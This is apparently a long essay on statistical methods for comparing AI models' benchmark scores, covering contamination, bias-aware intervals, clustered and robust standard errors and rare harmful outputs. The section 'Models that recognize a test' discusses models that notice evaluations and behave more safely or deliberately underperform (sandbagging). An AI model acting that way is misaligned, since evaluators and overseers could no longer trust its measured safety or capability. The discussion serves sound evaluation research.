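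*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* includes a small comparison of newer models on 89 coding tasks with altered requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%, so Kimi's lead shrank by only 2.5 points, from 8.0 to 5.5. The altered tasks may be harder, which could explain some of the drop in both scores.

Evaluators can therefore widen the interval if the developers document the overlap, or if tests on rewritten questions support a small bound for these models. Otherwise they should compare the models on new or private tasks. If they have only public tasks and no credible limit on exposure, they should not present a small lead as a difference in ability. Recent scores cannot separate ability from exposure either. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* reported that the best pass rate on the public part of SWE-Bench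 Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which could reflect better models, greater exposure or both.

### Practice on the same kind of task

The share-of-items bound requires that exposure help only on items the model has seen. But *Soft contamination* describes how training on close variants of test items can also improve scores on items that have no variant in the training data. A developer can also train a model on thousands of similar exercises without using any test item. Scores on every task could then improve, so the bound becomes 100 points.

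Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, 2025) measured this effect in 56 base models. With equal training compute, models from after November 2023 scored 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. They then gave every model the same additional training on relevant exercises, and the newer models' lead fell to 0.5 points on both benchmarks and was no longer significant.

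Memorized test questions probably don't explain the original gap. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no clear lead in the usual format, which scores the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. When the researchers listed the answer options as in MMLU, a large lead appeared on the same questions. The newer models had apparently received more training on multiple-choice questions. The researchers also found that training only some of the older models on the exercises recreated the gap, and training all of them removed it.

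Equal training also makes different benchmarks rank models more similarly. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) trained 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks. The average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76, where 1 means identical rankings.

The correction adds its own nuisance condition, the choice of training material. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that one model's accuracy on a math benchmark varied by more than 16 points depending on the training set. They propose training on a single solved example and then on the test questions without their answers. For each test question, the model generates several answers and is rewarded for agreeing with the most common one. With this method, accuracy varied by less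 than 1 point across choices of the solved example.

In the main experiment, models specially trained in mathematical reasoning scored on average 27 points higher than their base model. That gap almost disappeared after all of them had gone through the new method. Versions trained on the output of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, kept an advantage, so the method does not erase every difference.

The corrected estimate compares what the models can do after the same preparation, which suits a company that plans to train a model itself. Someone who will use the models as they are wants the original difference, and the extra practice is a real advantage to them if it carries over to their tasks. Evaluators also can't expect equal practice to erase memorized answers, and they can provide it only if they can train both models. If they want to compare underlying ability but cannot train the models,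 they have no defensible bound and should not report a difference.

### Models that recognize a test

Tests can also mislead when a model notices that it is in one. It may behave more safely than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately score below its ability on a capability test, which researchers call sandbagging. The estimand here is behaviour outside the test, and the bias in one model's score is

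share of tests recognized × average change in score when the model recognizes a test

Suppose model A behaves safely in 95% of test cases and model B in 90%. If A recognizes at most 20% of the cases as tests and B at most 5%, and recognition can only make them look safer, then A's rate in ordinary use is between 75% and 95%, and B's is between 85% and 90%. A's rate minus B's could be anywhere from −15 to 10 percentage points.

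Evaluators rarely know the share of tests that a model recognizes. They can count how often it says it is being tested, but it may notice without saying so. The count also depends on the setting. Kimi K2.5 made such remarks in about 7% of runs in one simulated environment and about 25% in another. It behaved similarly whether or not it made them. Either recognition had little effect on its behaviour or it often recognized the test without saying so, and evaluators cannot tell which from the count.

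Changing the test setup gives some information about a model's sensitivity to it, but only if each change is made separately. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared two configurations of one model. The first ran on the developer's servers with reasoning on and a content filter active. The second ran on another company's servers with reasoning off and no filter. Any of these changes could cause a difference in results, so the difference would not by itself measure the effect of recognizing a test.

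A model that deliberately underperforms has a true score at least as high as its measured score. If A scored 80% and B scored 75%, and each might have failed any number of tasks on purpose, their true scores could be anywhere from those values up to 100%. A's true lead is then between −20 and 25 points, and a larger evaluation would not narrow that range.

Earlier models are of little help in choosing a smaller bound. Assuming that a new effect is equally likely to take any rank among past ones requires the new model to resemble the old ones in the relevant way. But a more capable model may be better at recognizing tests, and a change in training can alter what it does when it recognizes one. Other properties that depend on training have changed abruptly between versions. For example, Kimi K3 revealed hidden test requirements on 1 of 63 tasks during normal work and its successor did so on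 9, so a bound based on the older model would have been much too low.

A side experiment cannot fully show how much a model's behavior changes when it is tested, because evaluators would need to compare the test with ordinary use, and any experiment they run is another test. A model that deliberately hides an ability may hide it in both tests, in which case the measured change would be zero however large the true change was.

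Evaluators can report an ordinary difference in behaviour under the test conditions, if they describe it that way. They should not report a difference in ordinary use unless they have evidence from such use or another strong reason to bound the effect. Success on a capability test is still good evidence that a model can do the task, so the scores of 80% and 75% support minimum levels of ability on those tasks. However, subtracting one minimum from the other does not give a minimum for A's lead.

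### Scores that keep rising with the budget

Even without deliberate underperformance, a model may score below what it could achieve with more computing power. The token-budget experiments by McFadyen and colleagues show why this gap can be impossible to bound from the available data. They counted a score as still rising if its growth over the last doubling of the budget was equivalent to at least 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens.

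By this measure, all ten models tested on 71 cybersecurity challenges were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, and all six models tested on Terminal-Bench were still improving at 10 million tokens. On a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens.

The average gain of 1.3 points on Terminal-Bench can make the possible bias look too small, because it came from raising the budget by little more than a third. If equal percentage increases in budget kept adding equal gains, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points. Gains could also slow down or speed up beyond 10 million tokens, where the experiment has no data. The only certain upper limit on each score is 100%, which, as with deliberate underperformance, leaves a range for A's lead that is far too wide to be useful.

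A flat curve is better evidence of a limit, but only for the method tested. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple techniques, and a different scaffold or more parallel attempts might raise a score that had stopped growing. On HealthBench Hard, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. Evaluators could defend a small bound on how much a larger budget would raise those scores in the same setup, but not on how far the scores fall below the best that any setup could produce.

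Evaluators can avoid this problem by naming a token budget in the estimand. If they are worried about attackers with 50 million tokens per task, they can run both models at 50 million and report the difference there, with no allowance for what might happen at 500 million. If they cannot afford to run the models at that budget, or if the claim has no budget limit, they should report each model's score as a lower bound on its full capability and not report a difference in full capability.

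## When the error variance is unknown, uneven or badly estimated

The exact theory behind bias-aware intervals assumes that random errors are independent, follow a bell curve and share one variance that the evaluators know. Benchmark results violate all of these assumptions. Most scores are either 0 or 100, and their variance depends on how hard each task is for the model. Many tasks share a source, and an agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Evaluators therefore have to estimate the SE from the results, and a formula that ignores these features can produce an estimate as small as a third of the correct value.

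### How an error in the SE affects the interval

Suppose the true SE in the running example is 1.5 points, but the evaluators calculate 1.05, 30% too low. With a bias bound of 3 points, their interval extends 3 + 1.645 × 1.05 = 4.7 points to each side instead of 5.5. If the bias reaches 3 points, that leaves only 1.7 points for random error. This is 1.15 true standard errors instead of 1.645, so coverage falls from 95% to 87.5%. An ordinary 95% interval with the same mistake and no bias has coverage of 83%.

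The table gives the worst-case coverage for this mistake and for larger ones.

| Calculated SE as a share of the true SE | Ordinary interval, no bias | B = 1.5 points | B = 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 70% | 83.0% | 87.4% | 87.5% |
| 50% | 67.3% | 79.2% | 79.5% |
| 33% | 48.6% | 70.3% | 70.8% |

A larger bound B reduces the loss of coverage because the part of the interval that comes from B does not depend on the SE. It cannot eliminate the loss, because in the worst case the bias uses up that whole part, and the rest of the interval is too short for the random error however large B is. This is why the last two columns hardly differ.

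Underestimating the standard error (SE) has the same effect as setting the bias bound too low. If the SE is 30% too low, the interval still has at least 95% coverage for any bias up to about 2.3 points. Evaluators who chose a generous bound may therefore still get the coverage they intended, but they have used up margin that they meant for bias from the scaffolds.

### Variance that differs between tasks

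If a model solves a task with probability p, the standard deviation of its score on one attempt is 100 × √(p(1 − p)) points. This is 50 points for p = 0.5, 30 for p = 0.9 and 10 for p = 0.99. Uneven variance is not a problem for a plain average of the task-by-task differences, because every task has the same weight and the usual formula estimates the average variance. It matters when tasks have different weights, as they do in the penalized regression.

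In the example with 50 swapped tasks, the best weights made each swapped task count four times as much as an ordinary one, and a single variance for all tasks gave an SE of 1.8 points. But suppose A alone solved 7 of the swapped tasks and B alone solved 6. The models then disagreed on 26% of the swapped tasks and only 10% of the others, so the noisiest results have the largest weights. Armstrong and colleagues handle this with a robust standard error:

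SE = √( Σ aᵢ² × residualᵢ² )

Here aᵢ is the weight on result i, and the residual is the difference between that result and the regression's prediction. The formula gives 2.4 points, and the interval for A's lead becomes −1.0 to 9.6 instead of 0.1 to 8.5.

Armstrong and colleagues still choose the weights as if the variance were equal, and use the robust SE only for the interval itself. If the variance is unequal, those weights may not give the shortest interval. In this example, the plain average would have given a shorter one, 0.1 to 9.9. But coverage does not depend on having the best weights.

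Evaluators should apply the robust formula to the 500 task-by-task differences, not the 1,000 separate runs. A regression with a separate effect for every task gives the two runs of each task residuals of equal size and opposite sign. Adding up their squares as if they were independent gives an SE of 1.06 in the running example, about 30% too low. Armstrong and colleagues' large-sample results avoid this problem by assuming that there are few unbounded effects compared with the number of observations, but that assumption fails here because there are 500 task effects for 1,000 runs.

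### Tasks that come in groups

Some evaluations ask several questions about one passage, or translate one question into many languages. If a model misreads the passage, it may get all the questions about it wrong, so ten such questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones. Miller used results from Anthropic's models to compare clustered standard errors, which account for these groups, with standard errors that do not.

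| Evaluation | Questions | Groups | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (math in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

Chandrahas attributes the threefold figure to repeated answers to the same question, but it comes from questions that share a passage.

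For a difference between two models, the clustered formula first adds up the deviations within each group and then squares the sums:

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ over groups (sum of Dᵢ − D̄ within the group)² )

If A's advantage is about the same throughout a group, the deviations in that group add up instead of cancelling, which increases the SE. If every group has m tasks, the SE is about √(1 + (m − 1)ρ) times the ordinary SE, where ρ is the correlation between two results from the same group. Suppose the 500 tasks in the running example came from 50 code repositories with ten tasks each, and ρ was 0.1 for the differences. The SE would rise from 1.5 to 2.1 points, and the interval would run from −1.4 to 11.4.

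Miller's ratios are for single scores. The correction for a difference between two models may be smaller, because pairing removes whatever makes a group equally hard for both. The effect was milder in *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which ranks models by comparing their research proposals. Six comparisons shared each set of background literature, and accounting for this widened the models' intervals by 11% to 27% without changing their ranking.

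Clustered standard errors need many groups. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) repeatedly drew 100 math problems from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that makes many variants of each question by changing details in a template. Each set of 100 problems came from between 10 and 100 templates. Qiu compared ordinary intervals with those from a cluster bootstrap, which estimates random error by resampling whole templates.

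| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage, ordinary interval | Coverage, cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary intervals had nearly the same width in every row, so a reader could not have detected a problem from them. On SWE-bench Verified, with 40 tasks from two repositories, the cluster bootstrap had 53% coverage. With a single repository, it had no coverage because there was nothing to resample.

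Qiu's correction takes ρ from other data, such as a pilot on different questions or the public results of earlier systems, and multiplies the ordinary SE by the factor above. This restored coverage to between 93% and 98% for average success rates, but coverage fell as low as 76% for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. To compare two models, evaluators would need the ρ of differences between earlier pairs of models, which may not equal the ρ of single scores.

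The correct grouping depends on the claim. SWE-bench Verified has only 12 repositories, so a claim about how two models compare on code from other repositories rests on at most 12 independent pieces of evidence. If the claim is only about more tasks from the same 12, there is no need to treat repositories as random groups. Qiu also warns against treating subject or difficulty as a source of clustering. When the mix of subjects and difficulties varied between samples of MATH-500 problems, the formula appeared to fit well, but holding the mix constant removed the problem.

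Human labels used to correct an AI judge can also come in groups. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) tested PPI++ on frames from video broadcasts. Intervals that treated the frames as independent contained the true value in only 25% to 54% of repetitions. Intervals from a version that accounted for the groups contained it in 93% to 95%, except in one setting with few labelled groups, where they contained it in 88%.

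### Runs that give different results

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much a single run's score varies by chance. They tested three models in two scaffolds at two temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next token). Each of the 12 combinations ran ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, or 60,000 attempts in total. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. This range tends to grow with the number of runs, so the standard deviation is a better guide. It was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

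Small differences early in a run can change the result. In two attempts at one task, a model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens and then differed slightly in wording. One attempt then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task. On *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one agent's score on a single task ranged from 0 to 0.679 across runs with the same starting state.

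This luck adds to the spread of the task-by-task differences, so the paired SE already includes it. Evaluators should not add it again, but they can reduce it by running each task more than once. If, as before, it accounts for half the variance in the running example, five runs of each model on every task would lower the SE from 1.5 to 1.16 points. If the lead stayed at 5.0 points, the bias-aware interval would run from 0.1 to 9.9 and exclude zero.

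The evaluators must average each model's runs on a task before they calculate the SE. With ten runs per task, the SE is 1.11 points. Treating the ten runs on each of 500 tasks as 5,000 independent results would give 0.47, which is too small because repeated runs provide no information about how the models would do on other tasks.

The benefit of more runs depends on how much of the variance they can remove. In Miller's example, where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two answers per question reduce the variance of one model's score by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Repeated answers can help more when comparing models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that randomness in the answers usually contributes more to the variance of a paired difference than the choice of questions does.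 On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, the SE of a typical difference was about 6 points without pairing or averaging. Either pairing or averaging repeated answers lowered it to 4 points, and doing both lowered it to 1 or 2.

Wang also gives a rule of thumb for readers who have only the published averages. On many evaluations, the SE of a paired difference is close to the SE of one model's score. For A in the running example, the rule gives 1.8 points, while the correct paired SE is 1.5 and the unpaired SE is 2.6. The rule is good enough for a rough check, but evaluators who have the task-level results should use them.

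Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that each agent needs about nine runs for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement, and 36 runs for a 1-point improvement. These numbers are for the same fixed tasks and assume no bias. If the bias could be as large as 3 points, no number of runs could guarantee detecting a 2-point lead.

In the experiment, setting the temperature to zero never clearly made results more stable, and for one combination the standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. It can also change what evaluators are measuring, as when one model's average score in the same scaffold fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller likewise advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise.

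### Standard errors from mixed models

A mixed model can also be used to estimate the SE. In a simple version, the log-odds that an AI model answers a question correctly are the sum of the AI model's ability and the question's easiness, and easiness follows a bell curve across questions. Fitting this to many AI models at once uses all the information in their results about the questions.

Keller and colleagues tried the approach on 22 models and three benchmarks. When the assumptions were right, it gave nearly the same estimates of generalized accuracy as simple averages, with narrower intervals. The fitted model also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. According to NIST, models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, about tables and logical fallacies. They were less consistent on individual fallacy questions, while the table questions differed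 more from each other. Repeated runs should therefore help more for the fallacies, and additional questions more for the tables.

A mixed model that compares two AI models must allow each to do better on different questions. If it includes only a question difficulty shared by both, the SE of the difference can be too small. Evaluators also need to convert the result from log-odds to percentage points before they apply the bias bound B.

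When the bias bound is large, a smaller SE shortens the interval only modestly. A 20% smaller SE would shorten an ordinary interval by 20%, but would shorten the bias-aware interval in the running example by only 9%, from 5.5 to 5.0 points on each side. Because this gain is small and requires additional assumptions, the simpler paired or clustered SE is usually better unless the evaluation has few tasks and results from many models.

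### When the bell curve is a good enough approximation

With an estimated SE, a bias-aware interval has 95% coverage only approximately, and the approximation improves as the evaluation grows. Armstrong and colleagues prove this under several conditions:

- The errors are independent of each other. If tasks come in groups, evaluators need a version of the argument for independent groups.
- Each error has a variance above some fixed minimum, and extreme errors are rare. Scores between 0 and 100 meet the second requirement, but a task that a model always solves has no variance.
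- The weights do not depend on the scores.
- No single result dominates the weights, and the regression predicts the scores accurately enough for its residuals to give a good SE. The more weight one result has, the more accurate the predictions must be.

Evaluators can check for dominant results with the Lindeberg weight, which is the largest squared weight divided by the sum of all the squared weights:

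Lindeberg weight = max aᵢ² / Σ aⱼ²

In the running example, the largest share of the sum of squared weights that comes from one task is 1/500, or 0.002. It is only 0.013 when 50 swapped tasks each count four times as much as the others. In the earlier example with five swapped tasks out of 200, it is about 0.20 for the long regression and 0.09 for the best mixture of the short and long regressions. Armstrong and colleagues, following Noack and Rothe, use 0.075 as a limit and describe it as a simple benchmark, not a value derived from theory. If evaluators apply the same limit to groups, even 12 repositories of equal size would exceed it, since 1/12 is 0.083.

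When the weight is too high, Armstrong and colleagues delete the result with the largest weight, fit the regression again, and repeat until the check passes. Which result they delete depends on the test conditions, not the scores, so evaluators cannot use the deletions to favour a model. In the lottery study, one deletion changed the ℓ1 interval for the fall in earnings from 2.2–9.8 cents per dollar to 2.9–10.8. The long regression needed three deletions, and its interval was then too wide to be useful. In the heart study, every method had a weight below 0.003.

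Deleting one of the five swapped tasks in the example would not help, because the other four would get even more weight. The evaluators could swap more tasks or, if they can't, search for the best weights among those that pass the check. Here that means relying more on the short regression and accepting a larger worst-case bias.

Even with equal weights, the approximation can be poor in a small evaluation. Bowyer and colleagues simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 questions, with the models' true accuracies spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Even with 100 questions, ordinary 95% intervals for one model's accuracy had coverage of only 92.5%, as if the SE were about 9% too small. The same shortfall in the SE would lower the worst-case coverage of a bias-aware interval to about 93%. In small samples, coverage was also too low for paired differences and grouped questions, even with the paired or clustered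 formulas.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals for small comparisons. In the simulations, these intervals had good coverage averaged over many possible accuracies, which does not guarantee 95% coverage at each one. An evaluator can still take such an interval, or any other with reliable coverage, and extend each end by B. If the original interval contains the difference under the test conditions at least 95% of the time, the extended interval contains the true difference at least as often, because the two differences are at most B apart.

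### Rare harmful outputs

Safety tests often count rare events. Suppose models A and B each respond to the same 300 requests, and A produces no harmful outputs while B produces six, so B's harmful rate is 2.0 percentage points higher. The usual formula gives A an SE of zero, even though 300 safe outputs don't prove that A never produces a harmful one. Resampling the results also gives zero, because every new sample of A's outputs contains only safe ones.

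The Wilson score interval avoids this problem. For x harmful outputs out of n, it is

(x + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z / (n + z²) × √( x(n − x)/n + z²/4 )

where z is 1.96. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, explains that the centre of this interval is what one would get by adding about four imaginary results, half of them successes. The interval for A is 0% to 1.3%, and the interval for B is 0.9% to 4.3%. The Clopper–Pearson interval is an exact alternative. Its coverage is never below 95%, but it is usually wider than necessary.

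Newcombe's hybrid score interval, which Bowyer and colleagues mention as a better option than the normal formula, combines the two Wilson intervals. Its lower end for B's rate minus A's is

difference − √( (B's rate − B's lower limit)² + (A's upper limit − A's rate)² )

The upper end uses B's upper limit and A's lower limit in the same way. The version for paired data gives the same answer here because A had no harmful outputs, so the results show no correlation between the models.

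Now suppose the models ran with different content filters, which could have shifted the difference by at most 0.5 points in either direction. The first row of the table uses the usual bias-aware formula, and the other two rows extend each end of the interval by 0.5 points. The exact method uses a 97.5% interval for each model so that the total error rate is at most 5%.

| Method | A's harmful rate (%) | B's harmful rate (%) | B's rate minus A's, no bias | With a bound of 0.5 points |
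|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal formula | 0 to 0 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 0.2 to 3.8 |
| Wilson and Newcombe | 0 to 1.3 | 0.9 to 4.3 | 0.3 to 4.3 | −0.2 to 4.8 |
| Exact, both models together | 0 to 1.5 | 0.6 to 4.7 | −0.8 to 4.7 | −1.3 to 5.2 |

The normal formula would lead the evaluators to conclude that B is more harmful, but neither of the other methods supports that conclusion once the evaluators allow for the filters. The breakdown value is 0.34 points with the Newcombe interval, or about one harmful output in 300, and 0.67 points with the normal formula. A bound of 3 points was reasonable for programming scores of 75% and 80%, but here it would be larger than either model's measured rate.

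The exact method is too cautious because it allows both rates to be at their limits at once. An exact sign test on the six requests where the models differed gives a p-value of 0.03, so there is some evidence of a difference under the test conditions. The sign test does not estimate the size of the difference or account for the filters.

The earlier results about nearly optimal interval length do not apply here, because the errors are far from normal with so few harmful outputs. A shorter valid interval may therefore exist.

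Grouping is especially troublesome when events are rare. Suppose the 300 outputs were ten responses to each of 30 requests, with a correlation of 0.3 between responses to the same request. The factor 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 reduces the effective sample size to 81, and A's upper limit rises from 1.3% to 4.5%. The interval for the difference, before any allowance for bias, would run from −2.8 to 7.9 points. Anglin's simulations with grouped texts show that evaluators also need to adjust the multiplier for the small number of groups, which would widen the interval further. Evaluators cannot estimate the correlation from A's results, because all 300 are the same, so they would have to use other models or an earlier test with more harmful outputs.

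## Choosing between this interval and other methods, and reporting the result

Evaluators who have a difference, a standard error (SE) and a bias bound can compute a bias-aware interval, but another method may suit their question better. The table applies the main alternatives to the running example, which has a measured lead of 5.0 points, an SE of 1.5 and a bias bound of 3.

| Method | What the evaluators need | 95% interval for A's lead |
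|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interval | Scaffolds that cause no bias | 2.1 to 7.9 |
| Bias-aware interval | A limit of 3 points on the bias | −0.5 to 10.5 |
| Redesigned experiment | New runs, with each model in both scaffolds | New estimate plus or minus 2.9 |
| Bayesian prior on the bias | Probabilities for the possible biases, here a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 | 0.8 to 9.2 |
| Random effects | Results from many scaffolds | Impossible from these data alone |
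| Interval for a partly identified quantity | A lower and an upper limit on the lead, here 2.0 and 8.0 | −0.5 to 10.5 |
| Bias-bounded judging | Repeated grading of slightly altered answers | None |

### Running the comparison again

If the evaluators can still run both models, they should usually redesign the experiment. Swapping the scaffolds on a random half of the tasks takes the same 1,000 runs and, as in the earlier swapping example, gives an interval of about 2.9 points either way without assuming a bound on the bias.

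The new design is also much more likely to detect a real lead. If A is truly 5 points better, the new design has a 92% chance of showing it. The bias-aware interval from the original experiment has a 38% chance if the scaffolds made no difference, and a 1% chance if they favoured B by the full 3 points.

The result is A's lead averaged across these two scaffolds, so a claim about a third scaffold would still need a bound. The bias-aware interval is mainly for comparisons that nobody can rerun, for example because the developer has retired the model, keeps its scaffold private or has published only the scores.

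### Giving the bias a probability distribution

A bias bound allows every bias up to 3 points and treats none as more likely than another. A Bayesian analyst instead states a prior, a probability distribution that describes how likely each bias is. Suppose the prior is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the analyst has no prior opinion about A's lead. The bias and the random error are independent, so their variances add:

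half-width = 1.96 × √(1.5² + 1.5²) = 4.2 points

The bias-aware interval extends 5.5 points to each side. The two assumptions look similar because this prior puts 95% of its probability on biases of less than 2.9 points. The Bayesian interval is shorter because large biases are rare under the prior and would rarely coincide with a large random error in the same direction.

The shorter interval has 95% coverage on average over comparisons whose biases follow the prior, but not for each possible bias. Its coverage is at least 95% only for biases up to about 1.7 points, and it falls to 78% at a bias of 3 points. With 8,000 tasks, coverage at that bias would fall further, to 53%, because the random error that sometimes offsets the bias shrinks as tasks are added.

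The data cannot correct a poor prior, because the results depend only on the sum of A's true lead and the bias. *Plausible GMM* (Chernozhukov, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem in economic models whose equations may hold only approximately, and finds that the prior's influence does not disappear as the sample grows. The paper proves that its intervals have the averaged kind of coverage, which it takes from *Plausibly Exogenous* (Conley, Hansen and Rossi, 2012). It also shows that a two-point prior reproduces the bias-aware interval in large samples. In the running example, that prior says the bias is either −3 or 3 points, with equal probability.

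| Prior for the bias | Interval for A's lead | Coverage if the bias is 3 points | Probability that A is no better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, standard deviation 1.5 | 0.8 to 9.2 | 78% | 0.9% |
| Anything from −3 to 3, equally likely | 0.6 to 9.4 | 82% | 1.1% |
| Either −3 or 3, equally likely | −0.5 to 10.5 | 95% | 4.6% |

A prior is better when evaluators have enough evidence to say which biases are likely, or when someone needs a probability to make a decision. Evaluators who use a prior should also report how far they could widen it before the conclusion changed. For the bell-curve prior, the interval includes zero once the prior's standard deviation exceeds about 2.1 points.

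### Treating scaffolds as a random sample

A random-effects model estimates this distribution from data by treating the scaffolds as random draws from a population and estimating how much their effects vary. If the effects have a standard deviation of 1.06 points, the difference between two independent draws has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.06 = 1.5 points, which gives the same interval as the bell-curve prior. The original comparison cannot be used to estimate the standard deviation of the scaffold effects, because each model ran in only one scaffold.

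Even an experiment with several scaffolds may have too few to estimate the average lead precisely. Claude Opus 4.7's three leads over Gemini 3.1 Pro in Starace's GAIA experiment (−13.6, 8.5 and −3.6 points) average −2.9 points, with a standard deviation of 11.1. With only three values, a 95% interval for the average lead across all such scaffolds extends 4.3 standard errors to each side, from about −30 to 25 points. If the leads kept varying this much, it would take about 22 scaffolds to narrow the interval to 5 points either side. The standard deviation is also imprecise with three scaffolds, since its 95% interval runs from about half to six times the estimate.

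The assumption of random draws is doubtful when developers choose their own scaffolds. If A's developers tried 20 scaffolds and kept the one in which A did best, that scaffold's effect is not typical of the population, and the bias probably favours A. Random effects are more suitable when one team runs the models in many scaffolds that it did not select for their results, and wants to make a claim about scaffolds in general. The mixed models that evaluators use to estimate standard errors similarly treat test questions as random draws.

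### Quantities that the data only narrow to a range

Econometricians call a quantity partly identified if even unlimited data would only narrow it to a range. A's lead is an example, because even if the measured difference stayed at 5.0 with unlimited tasks, a bias of up to 3 points in either direction would mean the true lead could be anywhere from 2.0 to 8.0.

With limited data, analysts can construct an interval that contains this whole range 95% of the time, or one that contains the true value 95% of the time. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, introduced the second kind, which is shorter because, as with the bias-aware interval, nearly all misses fall on one side when the range is wide. Their interval extends c standard errors beyond each end of the estimated range, where c solves

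Φ(c + width of the range/SE) − Φ(−c) = 0.95

In the running example, the width is 6 points and c is 1.645, so the interval runs from −0.5 to 10.5. The bias-aware interval is the same here and for any known bound, because c equals the bias-aware critical value minus B/SE.

Imbens and Manski's approach becomes more useful when the data determine the range. Their example is an average with missing values. Suppose A and B had used the same scaffold, but a server fault had destroyed 15 of A's 500 results and the evaluators had counted them as failures. Counting them as successes would raise A's score from 80% to 83%, so its lead on these tasks is between 5.0 and 8.0 points. If both ends have an SE of about 1.5, the interval runs from 2.5 to 10.5, so A is better even if all 15 missing attempts would have failed.

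Stoye (2009), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, pointed out that Imbens and Manski's final result implicitly assumes that, when the range is very narrow, its width can be estimated almost exactly from the data. This assumption normally holds for missing results, but it can fail if the two ends of the range come from separate experiments.

For that case, Stoye (2020), in *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters*, gives a simple rule. Suppose one experiment could only have favoured B and puts A's lead at 4 points (SE 1.5), while another, on different tasks, could only have favoured A and puts it at 6 points (SE 2). The true lead should then be between 4 and 6. The rule has three steps:

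1. Extend the range by 1.64 standard errors at each end. This gives 1.5 to 9.3.
2. Average the two estimates, giving each a weight proportional to the other's SE, and compute the ordinary 95% interval around that average. This gives 2.5 to 7.2.
3. Report everything that is in either interval, which here is 1.5 to 9.3.

The second step matters when the experiments contradict each other. If the lower limit had come out at 8.5 points and the upper limit at 3, the first step alone would have given 6.0 to 6.3. That interval is misleadingly narrow, because a lower limit so far above the upper one means that at least one assumption about the direction of the bias is probably wrong. Stoye's rule gives 3.8 to 8.5, but even this interval has guaranteed coverage only for a weighted average of the two limits, which may not be A's true lead. The evaluators should therefore first find out which assumption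 failed.

These methods are better when evaluators have to estimate the limits, as they do when they know only a range for an AI judge's error rates. More detailed data can narrow such a range without new tasks. When Chen and colleagues used three language models to label toxic text, they roughly halved the range for the share of toxic texts by using limits on each model's error rates instead of counting votes.

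### Limiting how easily a judge changes its scores

"Bias-bounded evaluation" sounds similar but solves a different problem. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, want to limit how much an AI judge's scores change when someone makes an irrelevant change to the answers, such as reformatting them. The evaluators grade a batch of answers, make such changes, grade the batch again and calculate the typical change in the scores. They then shrink the scores towards a central value and add a small amount of random noise. The guarantee is

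probability(change in the scores > τ) ≤ δ

where the change is the overall distance between the two sets of scores, τ (tau) is the tolerance and δ is the allowed failure rate. It applies to this batch and to changes with effects no larger than those the evaluators measured.

The theorem sets a maximum for the noise but no minimum, so shrinking the scores is what brings an unstable judge within the tolerance. Shrinking also reduces real differences. If all scores move halfway towards the centre, a 3-point bias becomes 1.5 points, but a real 5-point lead becomes 2.5, so the comparison between the models is no clearer than before.

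In tests with four judges on the 500 questions of Arena-Hard-Auto, the adjusted scores correlated 61% to 99% with the original rankings. This measures agreement with the same judge, and Feuer and colleagues make no claim about the judge's accuracy. A judge that always accepts more of B's wrong answers than A's could pass the stability test and still rank the wrong model first. The method suits automated systems that act on a judge's scores and should not react to formatting.

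### Decisions about capability and safety

When developers compete to have the most capable model, falsely claiming superiority may be the more serious error. In that case, the usual rule of claiming a lead only if the interval excludes zero is appropriate.

In a safety comparison, the more serious error may be failing to notice that a new model is less safe. Suppose a developer tests an old model and its proposed replacement on the same 500 risky requests. The old model responds safely to 475 of them (95%) and the new one to 470 (94%). Only the new model is unsafe on 15 requests, and only the old one is unsafe on 10. The difference, new minus old, is −1.0 percentage point with an SE of 1.0. The models ran with different content filters, which could have shifted the difference by at most 1 point in either direction.

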